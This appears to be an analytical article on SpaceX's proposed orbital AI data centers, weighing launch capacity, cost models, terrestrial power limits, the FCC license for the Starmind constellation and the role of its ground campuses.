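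SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kW per ton. If this refers to peak power, each satellite weighs about 2.1 tons and a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 18,000 tons. If it refers to average power, a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 14,000 tons. The company launched 1,041 tons in the first half of 2026, according to the August earnings call in SpaceX (2026). At that rate, launching even 14,000 tons would take almost seven years.

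SpaceX is relying on Starship to carry much more. Musk's target is 150 tons per launch, Patel reports. Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told investors that SpaceX aims for Starship to carry four times as much as its current Falcon 9 rocket, which might mean well under 150 tons. The table uses the heavier satellite and includes 100 tons as a middle case.

| Load per Starship | Launches for 1 GW | Launches for 4.6 GW |
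|---|---|---|
| 150 tons (Musk's target) | 120 | 550 |
| 100 tons | 180 | 820 |
| 53 tons (four times SpaceX's average load in early 2026) | 330 | 1,540 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because SpaceX's average includes customers' satellites that didn't fill the rocket.

Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared at three sites. If SpaceX used all of them for AI1s and met Musk's payload target, it could add about 1.2 GW a year, but it also needs Starship to launch its new Starlink satellites. By December, Starship had reached orbit twice.

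SpaceX's long-term goal of 100 GW a year would take about 12,000 launches a year at 150 tons each, or one every 44 minutes. Patel estimates about 10,000 using rougher assumptions. When he asked Musk about this, Musk said SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 launches a year, and possibly 20,000 or 30,000. Musk added that as few as 20 or 30 ships could be enough if each flew again after about 30 hours.

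### What the cost models assume

SemiAnalysis has the most detailed public model. In it, Nishball and colleagues compare a 30.5 kW cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs on a satellite in 2026 with the same cluster in a ground data center.

| Cost per GPU-hour in 2026 | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building and power equipment | $6.29 | $0.36 |
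| Operation, including electricity | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after allowing for faults and spare chips | $10.91 | $2.49 |

Orbit costs more than four times as much as the ground. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, excluding chips, which the model spreads over five years. The ground facility costs $382,000 and lasts 15 years. Investors also demand a higher return from an unproven technology, so the model uses a 15% cost of capital for orbit and 10.3% for the ground. It adds 20% more GPUs in orbit because failed ones can't be repaired. This seems reasonable, since 14% to 27% of the chips would fail over five years at the rates SemiAnalysis reports.

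Free sunlight in orbit saves little money because energy is a small share of a data center's cost. Operating a data center on the ground, which mostly means paying for electricity, makes up only 9% of the total cost. Patel estimates that energy makes up about 15% of the cost and chips about 70%, and chips cost at least as much in orbit.

The 2026 figures are somewhat unfair to SpaceX because they describe a satellite it does not plan to build. The model's launch cost of $1.6 million implies a satellite weighing about a ton, with roughly 30 kW of power per ton, less than half of AI1's stated ratio. But lighter satellites and cheaper rockets would solve only part of the problem. Even if launches were free, the model's satellite would cost about $5.40 per GPU-hour, more than twice as much as computing on the ground.

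SpaceX therefore also needs to make the satellites very cheaply. Nishball and colleagues report that SpaceX hopes to launch cargo on Starship for $250 per kilogram, at which price launching 1 GW of AI1s would cost about $4.5 billion. Under the model's assumptions, the same computing on the ground would need about $4.2 billion of buildings and power equipment and $4.1 billion of electricity over five years. To cost no more than that, the satellites would have to be built for $3.8 billion, or about $460,000 each, without chips. At the model's current costs, a satellite with AI1's power would cost nearly $6 million. This rough calculation leaves out interest, spare chips and staff. If AI1 lasted ten years, the limit would rise to about $1.4 million per satellite, but its chips would be badly out of date by the end.

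SemiAnalysis expects the cost of orbital data centers to fall sharply. In its base case, they cost about 30% more than ground data centers by the early 2030s and the same around 2040. The forecast assumes much cheaper launches, radiators and solar panels, and satellites that last ten years instead of five from 2032. It also assumes that engineers largely solve the radiation and repair problems by about 2040. In a second scenario, which SemiAnalysis names after Musk, growth in ground capacity peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. Building on the ground becomes more expensive, and orbital data centers cost nearly the same by the early 2030s. Nishball and colleagues describe both scenarios as optimistic.

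The gap is smaller in other models, though they may not include the same costs. Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* describes one by the space engineer Andrew McCalip, who estimates that 1 GW in orbit would cost $42.4 billion, almost three times as much as on the ground. That implies a ground cost of about $14 billion to $15 billion, which is close to other estimates for the building and power equipment alone. If he left out the chips, adding Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion for them to both totals would make orbit about 1.7 times as expensive.

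That is within the range of 1.5 to more than 3 times that Canales found in four independent models. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed Starmind's license, but SemiAnalysis found an even wider gap. Jeff Bezos has the opposite interest, since his rocket company, Blue Origin, wants to launch its own data center satellites, but he also thinks orbit could take up to 20 years to become cheaper than the ground, according to The Decoder.

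### Whether power on Earth will run out

Musk's main argument, which does not depend on these costs, is about scale. He told Patel that power generation on Earth cannot physically grow as much as AI will need, so space is "the only place you can really scale". A terawatt of AI would need about twice the power the United States uses on average. Musk sees obstacles to every way of getting that much power: utilities take years to connect new customers, manufacturers have sold out of gas turbines until after 2030, and solar farms face tariffs and permit delays.

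Patel replied that the Earth is very big. He calculates that a terawatt of continuous solar power would take about 30,000 square miles of panels, around 1% of the country. He also thinks it unlikely that the industry would greatly increase production of advanced chips, which come from the most complicated factories in the world, but fail to build enough solar panels and turbines to run them, as Musk's argument requires.

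SemiAnalysis comes to a similar conclusion by adding up the sources of power. Nishball and colleagues start with the public grid, then add converted bitcoin mines, on-site generation, and new factories to make more power equipment. Together, these could raise data center capacity outside China from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030. Grid-connected facilities cost $12 million to $15 million per MW, and those with their own generators cost $15 million to $20 million, compared with about $100 million per MW for the satellite and launch in the SemiAnalysis model. Ground capacity added later will cost more, but not nearly enough to close that gap. The study also found that chip production was now a tighter limit than power, which satellites would not ease because they need the same chips.

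The difficulty of getting permission to build is a better argument for Musk than the space panels need. A reader who commented on Patel's notes argued that each new gigawatt needs a worse site than the last, with longer power lines and more lawsuits. SpaceX has met plenty of resistance in Memphis, Texas and Arizona. If moratoriums spread, something like the second SemiAnalysis scenario could happen even with enough land and fuel.

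SpaceX expects to add 10 GW on the ground in one year, so it evidently doesn't think power on Earth will run out by 2027. Its public arguments for data centers in orbit also serve its rocket business. Patel suggests that orbital data centers could provide work for Starship, as Starlink did for Falcon 9. He adds that if power on the ground did become the limit, SpaceX would be the only company able to launch computers on the scale required.

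### Starmind's timetable, factory and license

In January, SpaceX applied for permission to launch the satellites, but Musk did not confirm the name Starmind until 23 June (Wall, 2026, *Another 'Star' is born*). His dates for the first launch have since moved earlier. The June prospectus gave 2028 at the earliest. In August, Musk wrote that the Nvidia system would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028" (OODA Loop, *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*). He now considers the third quarter possible (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*).

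These are targets for a product that still needs flight tests. Abdullahi notes in *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* that SpaceX had not named a launch mission, a number of satellites or a customer for orbital computing. By contrast, it has rented out hundreds of thousands of GPUs on the ground.

SpaceX will build the satellites at its Gigasat factory in Bastrop, on a 1,000-acre site where it also plans to make solar cells. In June Musk said the solar buildings were under construction and work on the satellite building was about to start. He wanted the factory to produce satellites at a rate of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027, 10 GW a year later, and perhaps 100 GW a year after that. At a rate of 1 GW a year, the factory would make about 700 satellites, or 83 MW, in December 2027. The ground plan calls for more than 800 MW every month of 2027.

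The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) granted the license on 25 November 2026, rejecting objections from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. In passages quoted in David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026), the FCC found that the project would serve the public interest by advancing American leadership in space and AI. The license lets SpaceX launch up to a million satellites, which would have about 120 GW of power for tens of millions of GPUs, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026).

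The approval removes a legal obstacle but is poor evidence that the project will succeed. Canales reports that the FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers made commercial sense. It did not require a bond, which SpaceX would have lost if it missed its deadlines. The deadlines themselves are distant:

| Deadline | Satellites operating | Average computing power with AI1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 0.12 MW |
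| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

Riley reports that SpaceX loses the license if it misses any of the deadlines. SpaceX could meet them all and still have less computing power in orbit in 2035 than Musk wants on the ground by the end of 2027.

SpaceX also cannot yet launch most of the constellation. The FCC accepted its plan for avoiding space debris only for orbits below 600 kilometers. Four of the six groups of orbits are higher, and Canales found that nearly all the satellites would be in those four. SpaceX has to submit a final debris plan before it can use them. Low Earth orbit may also not have enough room for a million satellites. Estimates of how many can safely share it range from about 100,000 to more than a million, according to Nishball and colleagues, and orbits with near-constant sunlight are a small part of low Earth orbit.

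### Bridge, hedge or half of one system

SpaceX could be using the ground campuses only until satellites are cheap. This explanation best fits Musk's statements. In February, according to CoStar News' *AI pushes Elon Musk toward new data center frontiers in space* (2026), he predicted that running AI in space would make the most economic sense within two and a half to three years, which would be between August 2028 and February 2029. The prospectus also put ground computing first and the orbital projects later. On its website, SpaceX calls satellites "the fastest way to scale" because power is getting harder to find on Earth.

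Even if Musk is right about everything, SpaceX would need ground data centers for a few years. His target for computing power on the ground is 13 GW by the end of 2027. If the factory met his targets and its output grew smoothly in between, total computing power in orbit would pass that level around the middle of 2029. A ground campus could still be worth building for such a short time, because a new data center might pay for itself in one to two years at the rents SpaceX has been charging. One that opened in 2027 could therefore earn back its cost before the satellites took over.

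The later phases in Arizona are harder to explain as a stopgap until data centers in orbit become cheaper. They need new transmission lines that could take many years to build, and the buildings should last about fifteen years. If Musk expected orbit to be cheaper by early 2029, SpaceX would have little reason to plan 6 GW there. But it might just be keeping its options open, since applying for four phases costs little compared with building them.

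The campuses could also be a hedge in case satellites never become cheap enough. SpaceX doesn't describe them this way, but it warned in its prospectus that orbital computing might not be commercially viable, and under the SemiAnalysis base case it has good reason to prepare for at least another decade on the ground. Its spending is consistent with a hedge, as it has put billions of dollars into ground data centers before flying any AI satellites. Businesses that choose data center sites also seem cautious. Michael Rareshide of Site Selection Group told CoStar News in February that it was "hard to imagine data centers in space in the near term".

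Starmind may be a hedge for SpaceX's ground data centers, rather than the other way around. Nearly all of SpaceX's computing power and AI revenue through 2027 will come from the ground, and Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas expects that to still be true in 2030. SpaceX can develop Starmind while it continues to build on the ground, and use it heavily only if local opposition, permit freezes or power shortages make ground data centers too difficult.

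The third possibility is that the ground and orbital data centers are parts of one system. Musk said in August that SpaceX would use the Starmind computer "on the ground as well as in orbit". NVIDIA similarly describes Vera Rubin as a common architecture for SpaceXAI's data centers on the ground and those it plans in orbit. A shared design is only modest evidence for this possibility, because it would save money whether the ground sites were a stopgap, a hedge or permanent.

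The planned split of output from the Terafab chip factory doesn't show how much computing SpaceX wants on its campuses. Musk said in March that 80% of the output would go to space and 20% to the ground. But the ground chips would be for inference, including in Tesla's cars and robots, and SpaceX has said it will use only Nvidia chips in its data centers.

The difference between training and inference is better evidence for a lasting combination of ground and orbital data centers. SpaceX proposes satellites for inference and says the Starbase campus will train frontier models. Small, moving groups of satellites are poorly suited to training, so SpaceX would probably still need Starbase if Starmind worked. This argument doesn't cover all the land, because SpaceX also wants to run Grok for users and rent out inference on the ground, and it has not said how it would use the Arizona site. Cheap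 satellites could take over much of that inference work, which puts the later phases in Arizona at more risk than the training cluster in Texas.
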